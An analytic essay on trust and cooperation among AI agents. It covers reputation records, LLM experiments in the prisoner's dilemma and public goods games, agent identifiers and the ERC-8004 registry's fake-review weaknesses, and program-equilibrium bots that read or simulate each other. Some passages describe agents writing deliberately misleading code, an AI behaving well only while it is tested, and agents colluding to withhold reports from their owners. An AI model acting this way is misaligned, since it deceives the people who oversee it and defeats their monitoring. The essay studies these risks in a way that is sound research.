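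*The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that giving language-model agents more of their partner's history can erode cooperation, and that the size of the effect depends on the model and the game. For example, two Llama models that answered without reasoning first cooperated in nearly every round of the prisoner's dilemma, whether they saw no past rounds or 80.

### Whose conduct should count

A person usually has one body and one history, but a company can run the same model under many names, and many companies can each give it different instructions. If one of these agents cheats, other players have to decide whether to trust the rest.

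One agent's conduct is good evidence about another's if both share whatever caused it. Two copies of a model with the same instructions and tools will probably treat a partner the same way. If an owner told its agent to cheat, the owner's other agents deserve suspicion even if they run on different models. If a model cheats under many different owners, the model is the more likely cause. Outsiders can make these comparisons only if the record includes both the model and the owner.

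A single record for all of a model's agents can do little to deter any one owner from cheating. Suppose 1,000 owners use the same model, and one owner's agent cheats for a gain of 7 points. Others respond in a way that makes the model's users lose 52 points in total, but the cheating owner's share is only about 0.05 points. The shared record does give the model's developer a reason to prevent cheating, since the developer could lose customers.

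A separate record for each instance creates the opposite problem, because an owner can escape a bad record with almost no effort by closing one chat session and opening another. Holding an owner responsible for all of its agents avoids both problems, as long as the owner cannot easily register under a new name.

### Telling a model that it faces itself

Copies may also treat each other differently when they know they are copies. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) told some models that they were playing with "another AI agent" and others, falsely, that they were playing with themselves. Two models played 20 rounds of a public goods game, and in each round both had 10 points to contribute or keep. The experimenters also told each model to put collective welfare first, to maximise its own payoff, or simply to follow the rules.

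The table shows how many more or fewer points each model contributed per round, on average, when it was told it was playing with itself. In the second study, the researchers reworded the instructions, stopped repeating the opponent's name every round and no longer asked the models to explain their choices.

| Model | First study: both told to be collective / selfish | Second study: both told to be collective / selfish |
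|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 / +3.0 | −0.5 / +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 / +3.3 | −0.3 / +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 / +2.0 | +0.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | −2.8 / +2.6 | −0.1 / −0.6 |

In the first study, models seemed to trust a copy of themselves less when instructed to cooperate and more when instructed to be selfish, but most of this effect disappeared in the second study. In its explanations for a few rounds of the first study, Claude Sonnet 4 took the repeated mention of its opponent's name as a hint about the game, so repeating the name may have caused some of the difference.

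In a third study, four real copies of each model played together. Sonnet 4 with collective instructions contributed up to about 2.5 points more when it was told that it was playing with copies of itself, the reverse of its small drop in the two-player games. Only 7 of the 12 comparisons were statistically significant. The experiments show that naming the opponent can change what a model does, but they do not support a general rule about whether copies cooperate more.

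### Similarity scores

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave models a score for how similar their partner was to them, instead of a name. Nine models played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which each player got 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected, and a player who cooperated alone got nothing.

A model might treat the score s as the probability that its partner will make the same choice, and assume that the partner will otherwise defect. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 2s, and defecting has a payoff of 1, so the model should cooperate when s is above 50 per cent. (With the earlier payoffs of 30, 37, 17 and 0, the threshold is 17/30, or about 57 per cent.) Philosophers disagree about this reasoning, because a player's choice does not cause its partner to make the same one. A player who considers only what its choice causes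 should defect whatever the score.

Six of the nine models never cooperated at a similarity score of 0 per cent and always did at 100 per cent, with full cooperation starting between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at a score of 80 per cent, in 70 per cent of its answers, but never at 100 per cent. GPT-4o chose fairly randomly at every score. Each model gave only ten answers per score.

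The models were poor at judging whether a score was meaningful. When the researchers told them the score came from comparing random coin tosses or dice rolls, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 generally identified it as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100 per cent. An agent could exploit this by claiming to resemble its partner and then defecting.

Models that assessed the similarity themselves could also be too trusting. In one test, researchers measured how often pairs of models gave the same answers to very difficult exam questions. The scores were so low that the models almost always defected, earning 1.02 points on average. When each model instead read the other's answers and reasoning and judged the similarity, the average payoff rose to 1.62. The models judged themselves to be much more alike than their answers suggested. This raised payoffs here, but the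 same misjudgement could lead a model to trust a partner that reasons in a familiar style and intends to cheat.

Kundu and colleagues also warn that similar agents could collude against their users or other people. A seller's agent and a buyer's agent that run on the same model should not go easy on each other if their owners want them to bargain.

### Names for AI agents

Alan Chan and colleagues proposed in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) that each instance of an AI system, such as one chat session, should have an identifier that others can use to find information about it. They compare this with the identifier of a particular Boeing 747, which can also lead to information about other aircraft of the same type. Such an identifier could connect an instance's conduct with that of its model.

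Other proposals identify different things.

| Proposal or system | What a name identifies | Status |
|---|---|---|
| *IDs for AI Systems* | One instance, such as a chat session | Research proposal from 2024 |
| *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) | An agent, with possible links to its user, developer and deployer | Research proposal from 2024 |
| *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) | One agent, or a group of agents that share an attribute | Research proposal from October 2026 |
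| ERC-8004 | A registry entry controlled by a digital wallet | Proposed standard, in use since January 2026 |

The internet's existing login systems are not enough to support a shared reputation. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that an OAuth token, which lets a program act on a user's account, cannot link an agent's conduct with one company to its conduct with another. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) similarly distinguishes local identifiers, which work within one organisation's system, from global ones, which work anywhere on the internet. An agent with only local identifiers could cheat one company and start afresh with the next.

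Existing laws that require people to be told when they are dealing with an AI call only for a label. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests that they could also require an identifier. Companies that deal only with agents could also refuse any agent without an identifier. But criminals could steal identifiers, or use them to find and attack particular agents and their users.

Identifiers also don't necessarily limit each owner to one name. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* favours decentralised identifiers, which anyone can generate cryptographically without a central provider. These guarantee that no two agents share an identifier, but an owner whose agent has a bad record could still generate a new one.

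### A public registry in use

Ethereum's *ERC-8004* is a proposed standard for registering AI agents on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. It defines one registry for identities, one for reviews and one for independent checks of an agent's work. The identity and review registries went live on Ethereum's main network on 29 January 2026 and on two other blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base, a few days later. ERC-8004 was still a proposed standard in October, according to the paper *AgentValve* (2026).

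By 13 May, the three blockchains had 173,473 registered agents. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* that most were placeholders. Only 3 per cent of agents on Ethereum, 4 per cent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 per cent on Base had a valid registration file that listed a service. The registry for independent checks was not yet running on any of the three.

Each identity is a token that its owner can transfer. A cheat can therefore buy a name with a good record, and others may then trust it because of someone else's conduct. But the prospect of a sale could also keep an agent honest. Friedman and Resnick mention a model by the economist Steven Tadelis in which players who can secretly sell their names when they leave have a reason to keep cooperating until then. An owner can also change the registration file behind a name, so a long record may not describe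 the program now using the name.

The reviews are even less reliable. The registry stops an agent's owner from rating it, but the owner can review it from another wallet. Reviewers do not have to put down a deposit or show that they ever used the agent. Xiong and colleagues put the median cost of a review at 5.5 US cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
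|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers who appeared to be part of coordinated groups of fake identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no reviews left after removing theirs | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

A single review can also outweigh all the others, because the registry accepts almost any number as a score and can return a simple average. To move the average of n reviews from m to a target τ, an attacker has to submit

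(n + 1)τ − nm.

The agent with the most reviews had 1,552, averaging 99.9. One review with a score of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero. Even honest scores are hard to combine, since some reviewers enter a rating out of 5, others one out of 100, and others the agent's revenue in dollars.

The standard's designers expected users to choose which reviewers to trust rather than rely on this average, and they expected other services to rate the reviewers. Xiong and colleagues found that no system for rating reviewers existed yet. More than 98 per cent of the reviews contained neither a declared proof of payment nor a link to a task, so a service that tried to filter out fake reviews would have little to check.

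One possible remedy is to make agents deposit money that they lose if they cheat. In the online discussion of *ERC-8004*, one participant argued against building this into the standard, because a deposit offers little security without a way to verify claims and settle disputes. An entry fee of the kind Friedman and Resnick describe doesn't require anyone to decide whether an agent cheated, but honest agents have to pay it too.

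*AgentValve* proposes limiting how much new names can do instead of charging for them. Each established agent decides how much trust to extend to others, and those decisions limit the payments that can go through. Suppose honest agents together extend trust worth 100 dollars to one owner's agent. If the owner then creates a thousand more agents that vouch for one another, the group still cannot draw more than 100 dollars from the honest agents. An honest newcomer faces the same limit and can do little business until an established agent risks trusting it.

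## Known code: agents that can read or simulate one another

If an agent's name is linked to a record, others can learn what it did in the past. If they can read its program, they can also work out what it will do next, even if it has never played before. This allows a promise that people cannot make in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Suppose A tells B, "I will cooperate if you do." Both choose at the same time, so A cannot check B's choice first, and there is no later round to retaliate in. A's words give B no reason to cooperate. But if both hand the decision to programs, and each program receives the other's code before it chooses, A's program can do what A promised.

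### Comparing the two texts

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, started from the fact that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. In his version of the game, two owners each submit a program, and a shared computer runs both. Each owner can submit this one:

If the other program's text is the same as mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.

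If both do so, the texts match and each owner gets 30 points. If B's owner submits anything else, the texts don't match, so A's program defects, and B's owner gets 17 points by defecting or nothing by cooperating. Neither owner can gain by submitting a different program, so the pair is a program equilibrium. Defecting is as tempting as before, but B's owner cannot make the program defect without changing its text, and A's program detects the change before it moves, so it retaliates in the same round.

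Tennenholtz proved that programs of this kind can support much the same outcomes in a single round as the folk theorem allows in a repeated game, with the same minimum of 17 points for each owner. With more than two players, each program compares all the texts, and if one differs, it makes the move that harms that player most. The outcome need not be fair. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan 2026), Oesterheld gives the example of one program that always cooperates and another that cooperates 60 per cent of the time. With the payoffs used here, their owners average 18 and 32.8 points. The first owner accepts this because any other program would bring at most 17. Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium, as in the repeated game.

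If two programs cooperate only when their texts match, a single extra space makes both defect, even though both owners wanted to cooperate. The same happens if one owner rewords the rule as "if the texts differ, defect; otherwise, cooperate". The owners therefore have to agree on the exact text beforehand. Checking only for a friendly phrase in the other program would be unsafe, because anyone can copy the phrase into a program that defects. Oesterheld recalls that in an early tournament, around 2014, many programs searched for particular words, and that the winner contained such words but defected anyway.

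### Proving what the other program will do

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, replaced the comparison of texts with a search for proofs. Their program FairBot cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that its partner will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Such a proof uses the partner's code and the rules of arithmetic to show what the code will do. Extra spaces make no difference, because they do not change what the code does.

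Two FairBots seem to be stuck in a circle. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, and that depends on what the other can prove about the first. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent with their rules. Barasz and colleagues show that the two cooperate, using a result from logic called Löb's theorem. Take any claim S, and suppose one can prove that if a proof of S exists, then S is true. Löb's theorem states that a proof of S then does exist. The condition may sound as if every claim would meet it, but a system of proof cannot in general prove that its own proofs are reliable. Two FairBots meet it because of how they work:

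1. Let S be the claim that both FairBots cooperate.
2. Suppose a proof of S exists. It shows, among other things, that the second FairBot cooperates. That is what the first is looking for, so the first cooperates. The second cooperates for the same reason.
3. So if a proof of S exists, S is true. This reasoning uses only the code of the two programs, so it is itself a proof.
4. By Löb's theorem, a proof of S exists.
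5. Each FairBot finds it and cooperates.

It matters that FairBot looks for a proof of cooperation. Two copies of a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its partner will defect would both defect, even though that program sounds friendlier than FairBot. The same five steps would prove that both copies defect.

FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as the rules of proof never prove anything false. The partner's owner can get 30 points by choosing a program that provably cooperates with FairBot, but at most 17 with any other program, so FairBot against FairBot is also an equilibrium.

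A search through all possible proofs might never end, so a working FairBot limits the length of the proofs it searches and defects if it finds none. Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that two such programs still cooperate if they search far enough (Oesterheld, 2022, *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*). *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes an automated system that proves cooperation between pairs of programs. It writes the proofs in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check each step.

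### Running the other program

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a simpler program that needs no proofs. With a small probability e, it cooperates without looking at its partner. Otherwise, it simulates how the partner's program would act against it and does the same. Without the random cooperation, two such programs would keep simulating each other and never reach a decision.

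Suppose A and B both use this program with e = 0.05. A's program has a 1 in 20 chance of cooperating at once. Otherwise it runs B's program, which has the same chance of cooperating at once and otherwise runs A's program again. Eventually one of these runs cooperates without starting another. Each earlier run then copies the move of the run it started, so A's program cooperates in the real game. Each run has a 1 in 20 chance of being the last, so the chain averages 20 runs.

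A partner that always defects gets 37 points when the program cooperates outright and 17 otherwise, which averages

37e + 17(1 − e) = 17 + 20e.

This is less than the 30 points from mutual cooperation when e is below 0.65. A higher e shortens the chain but gives more to defectors.

| e | A constant defector earns | The program earns against that defector | Average length of the chain between two copies |
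|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 18 | 16.2 | 20 runs |
| 0.2 | 21 | 13.6 | 5 runs |
| 0.5 | 27 | 8.5 | 2 runs |

Oesterheld compares the program with tit-for-tat, and the arithmetic is the same as in the repeated game, where δ had to be at least 0.35 for cooperation to be worthwhile. Here, the program can punish defection only if it simulates its partner, so the simulation takes the place of a later round. The program runs that simulation with probability 1 − e, which must also be at least 0.35.

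### Reading in one direction

A company may publish its agent's code while the people who deal with the agent remain hard to predict. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) illustrates this with a trust game. Alice has 100,000 dollars in the bank and could let an AI from the company Bobble manage it. If the AI cooperates, it earns a 50,000-dollar profit, which Alice and Bobble split equally. But Bobble could have told the AI to fake a malfunction and take all 150,000 dollars. Alice can't check, so she keeps her money in the bank, and each side misses out on 25,000 dollars.

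Bobble then shares part of the AI's code. For 7,000 dollars, Alice can hire a programmer to run it in isolation and see what it is going to do. If she always did this, Bobble would never cheat and she would be wasting her money. If she never did, Bobble would cheat every time. In the equilibrium that leads to a deal, Bobble cheats 7 per cent of the time, and Alice runs the test five times out of six and otherwise trusts the AI blindly. The expected gains, in thousands of dollars, are:

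- Alice, if she tests: 0.93 × 25 − 7 = 16.25
- Alice, if she trusts blindly: 0.93 × 25 − 0.07 × 100 = 16.25
- Bobble, if it cooperates: 25
- Bobble, if it cheats: 150/6 = 25

Neither can improve on this alone, and both do better than with no deal.

If the test were cheaper, Alice would still use it five times out of six, because at that rate Bobble gains nothing by cheating more. Bobble would cheat less, only 1 per cent of the time if the test cost 1,000 dollars. If the test costs more than 20,000 dollars, Alice does better to walk away, so Bobble has a reason to keep the cost below that. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) suggests that someone in Bobble's position might make the machine easier to understand or help to pay for the test. Even then, the two may not reach a deal, because walking away is also an equilibrium. If Alice expects Bobble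 to cheat at least 72 per cent of the time, a 7,000-dollar test is not worth its price.

Bobble benefits because Alice's doubt about its AI is the only obstacle to a deal. In another of Kovařík and colleagues' examples, the player who can be simulated depends on a secret. Two partners can start a business that earns 100 points for each. One of them then puts the profit in an account with a four-letter password. A wrong guess would send the other partner to jail, so that partner doesn't try. But a partner who could simulate how the password was chosen would know it and steal the money, ending up with 200 points and leaving the victim with −10. The partner who can be simulated foresees this and refuses to start the business, so each misses out on 100 points.

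When one player's gain is always the other's loss, a player never benefits from being open to simulation. Oesterheld told Filan that this is why trading firms do not reveal how their programs work. The game Diplomacy mixes cooperation and conflict, so a bot benefits if its neighbours can verify that it keeps its promises but is worse off if they can predict where it will attack next.

Owners can respond by disclosing only part of the code, as Bobble does. The partner with the password could reveal how they treat business partners but not how they choose passwords. A Diplomacy bot could publish its rule for retaliation but keep secret the random numbers behind its moves. In SearchBot's case, keeping those numbers secret removed most of what an opponent could gain by predicting its opening. Kundu and colleagues gave language models even less information, a single number for similarity. The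 hidden part of the code may override the disclosed part, so the other side needs some assurance that it won't.

### Readable retaliators and readable forgivers

Commentators on Cicero expected a bot that doesn't retaliate to do worse if others could see its source code. PrudentBot, a second program by Barasz and colleagues, shows how this could happen. It cooperates only if it can prove that its partner will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. It therefore defects against partners that would cooperate no matter what it did.

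| Readable program | Its move against PrudentBot | PrudentBot's move | Its points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Cooperate | Defect | 0 |
| FairBot | Cooperate | Cooperate | 30 |
| Always defects | Defect | Defect | 17 |

The program that always cooperates does worst of the three. If PrudentBot could not read its code, uncertainty might have protected the program, as uncertainty protected forgiving players in the anonymous Diplomacy games.

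FairBot does well partly because it can read PrudentBot in turn, but a person has no code to read. If an agent and a person play a single prisoner's dilemma and move at the same time, the agent cannot make its choice depend on the person's, so the person earns more by defecting, whatever the agent's code is. Readable code helps the agent in dealings with people only if the agent sees their move before it has to respond, as in a repeated game.

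A bot that retaliates can be safer when others can read its code than when they can't identify it. In the earlier Diplomacy example, attackers who could not tell the players apart had reason to avoid any stab worth less than 3 points. If a bot publishes code that makes it retaliate every time, it deters any stab worth less than 5 points, the full amount an attacker loses to retaliation. Few attacks are worth that much, so the bot seldom has to retaliate and take the losses that retaliating brings.

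Opponents who can read the bot's rule can also look for gaps in it. If the code defines betrayal as an attack on one of the bot's units or centres, an ally could secretly help a third player attack without the bot retaliating against it. Human players leave the boundary vague, so anyone planning a borderline betrayal has to guess how the victim will react.

### Language models that write readable strategies

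Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well language models can read and write strategies in code. In the reading test, models saw 239 programs that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and had to predict whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time, and 84 per cent of the time after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. The models were less accurate with programs that make random choices.

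Because the partner in this test never defects, a model could get every answer right without being able to tell an agent that retaliates from one that forgives.

In the writing test, two agents running on the language model Kimi-K2 each wrote a program to play a ten-round game. Each program received the other's code when it ran. After each game, the agents could inspect each other's programs and rewrite their own. The researchers told some agents to maximise their own score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. Each series lasted ten games, and the researchers repeated it ten times for each pairing.

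The agents also played the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid and collect coins of two colours. A player gains 1 point for a coin of its own colour, but loses 2 when the other player takes one. Players cooperate by leaving each other's coins alone.

The main results are payoffs rather than rates of cooperation. Agents of all types generally scored highest against agents instructed not to exploit anyone. The selfish and deceptive agents exploited these cooperative agents, but only moderately. The cooperative agents often wrote defences against what they had seen in their opponent's previous program, which may have limited their losses.

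Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the payoffs to simulate a population in which the more successful types become more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could become stable, depending on the starting mix, but in the Coin Game the selfish type always took over. The researchers suggest that cooperation survives in the prisoner's dilemma because tit-for-tat is easy to write, while a program for the Coin Game also has to account for movement and timing.

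It is hard to tell how much the readable code contributed. The programs analysed each other's code most in the first game and much less afterwards, relying instead on the moves so far. In the prisoner's dilemma, they became simpler and settled on variants of tit-for-tat. The agents that wrote them still paid attention to the other side's code between games. The researchers used GPT-4o to classify the programs, and it judged only 9.9 per cent of those from the second game onwards to be unrelated to the opponent's previous program. But with ten rounds in each game, ordinary retaliation could have supported cooperation without readable code, so measuring the effect of readability would require running the same games with the code hidden.

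Agents that learn by trial and error seem to need more than access to each other's strategies to cooperate. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite a 2020 study by Hutter in which such agents had that access but did not settle on cooperation.

The deceptive agents also wrote code that seemed meant mainly to mislead its reader. Publishing a program therefore does not guarantee that others will understand it. An owner who knows that a language model will inspect the code can make it look like tit-for-tat and hide an exception where the model is likely to miss it. FairBot would be harder to fool, because it defects unless it can prove that its partner will cooperate.

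### Whether the published code is the code that runs

Kovařík and colleagues point out that the other side might share fake source code or change the program after sharing it, which would make the code no more reliable than a spoken promise. Tennenholtz's game avoids this problem because the shared computer that lets the programs read each other also runs them. Companies whose agents trade with each other could also run them on a neutral host. Or they could use a secure processor that issues a signed statement of exactly which program it is running, so that others can check that it matches the published code.

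Either method can confirm that the right program is running, but the owner may be able to undo what it decides. If a program agrees to a payment and its owner cancels the transfer an hour later, the partner has gained nothing by reading the code. The owner could also run the published agent unaltered and send a second, unlisted agent to cheat the same partner. The host can prevent the first kind of cheating if it holds the money and pays out whatever the programs decide. Preventing the second requires a way to link agents to their owners, such as a lasting identity.

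Alice's test run works only if the AI cannot tell it is being tested, or cannot act on that knowledge. An AI that recognised the test could cooperate during it and then take the 150,000 dollars once Alice trusted it. If Alice knew it could do this, the test would be useless to her and she would walk away. Kovařík and colleagues expect tests to become harder to hide from agents as the agents grow more capable and the situations more complicated.

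### Reading a neural network

Each program in the theory takes only a few lines to describe, although FairBot's search for proofs would need a long program in practice. A language model's choice depends on billions of numerical weights, its instructions and the conversation so far. Nobody can find a rule such as tit-for-tat by reading the weights.

Two owners could still compare their agents' files without understanding the weights. If they run the same model with the same instructions, each can check that the other's agent is a copy. But copies can choose differently when they see different conversations or when the model picks its words partly at random, so matching files are good evidence of what the other agent will do but don't guarantee it.

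Proofs are much less practical. Oesterheld told Filan that he likes the proof-based programs but doubts that anyone can prove things about many real programs. Filan sees the proofs as a stand-in for well-founded beliefs that agents might have about each other. Neither claims to know whether Löb's theorem has an equivalent for such beliefs.

Simulation looks more promising, since one can run a model without knowing how it works. But Kovařík and colleagues assume that a simulation reveals the exact action the other player will take. If a model makes random choices, a test run shows only one thing it might do. A model that cheats 7 per cent of the time has about a 48 per cent chance of getting through ten independent test runs without cheating. Alice would need many more runs to be confident, and each costs money.

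Owners can avoid the difficulty by having the model write a short program that makes the decision, as in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment. People can inspect and test such a program, and sometimes prove things about it, though the researchers did not try to verify the programs their agents wrote. This approach suits decisions with clear inputs, such as whether to release a payment after a delivery. It works less well for negotiation in ordinary language, because a program can misread a conditional promise, as happened with the program that checked Diplomacy players' promises.

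### Cost and compatibility

Reading also takes time and computing power. If an agent needs a minute to reach a decision, a chain of 20 simulated decisions takes 20 minutes. Raising e to 0.5 cuts this to two minutes, and a partner still doesn't gain by defecting, but the program then loses half of its points against a partner that always defects. Oesterheld suggests that a program could first check whether its partner has the same design. If so, the chain will end in cooperation, and the program can skip running it.

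Owners who don't communicate may choose different designs, so Oesterheld worked out how the main ones behave when they meet. FairBot, PrudentBot and his own simulation program all cooperate with one another, and with a fourth program that looks for a proof that its partner will cooperate if it cooperates itself. PrudentBot has to allow for the simulation program's small chance of cooperating with a defector. The program that compares texts cooperates with none of them. Owners don't need to agree on the same code, or even the same method, as long as none of them requires an exact match of texts.

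These programs have an easy task, because the prisoner's dilemma has one obvious form of cooperation. Kovařík and colleagues also describe a game with two forms of cooperation. Both players earn 25 points if they choose the same one and lose 999 if they choose different ones. Reading each other's code can help if one side commits first and the other adapts. If both wait to adapt, they are back in the loop that Oesterheld's program was designed to escape, and the move that breaks it may now favour one owner over the other. In the interview, Oesterheld also leaves open how severely a program should punish a partner that cooperates 95 per cent of the time instead of always.

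### Cooperation at other people's expense

Conditional promises can also help players cooperate against somebody else. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of shops that promise to match any competitor's price. Customers may welcome the promise, but competitors then know that a price cut will win them no customers, so all the shops can charge the monopoly price.

AI agents could do the same when their owners rely on them to watch each other. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) considers agents in a prisoner's dilemma where each is tempted to report the others and cooperating means staying silent. Two such agents each have reason to report first if they cannot read each other's code. But if they can, each can run a program that stays silent as long as the other's does, and the owners lose the reports they were counting on.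 An owner who wants honest reports could keep the agents from seeing each other's code and inspect it for such a condition.
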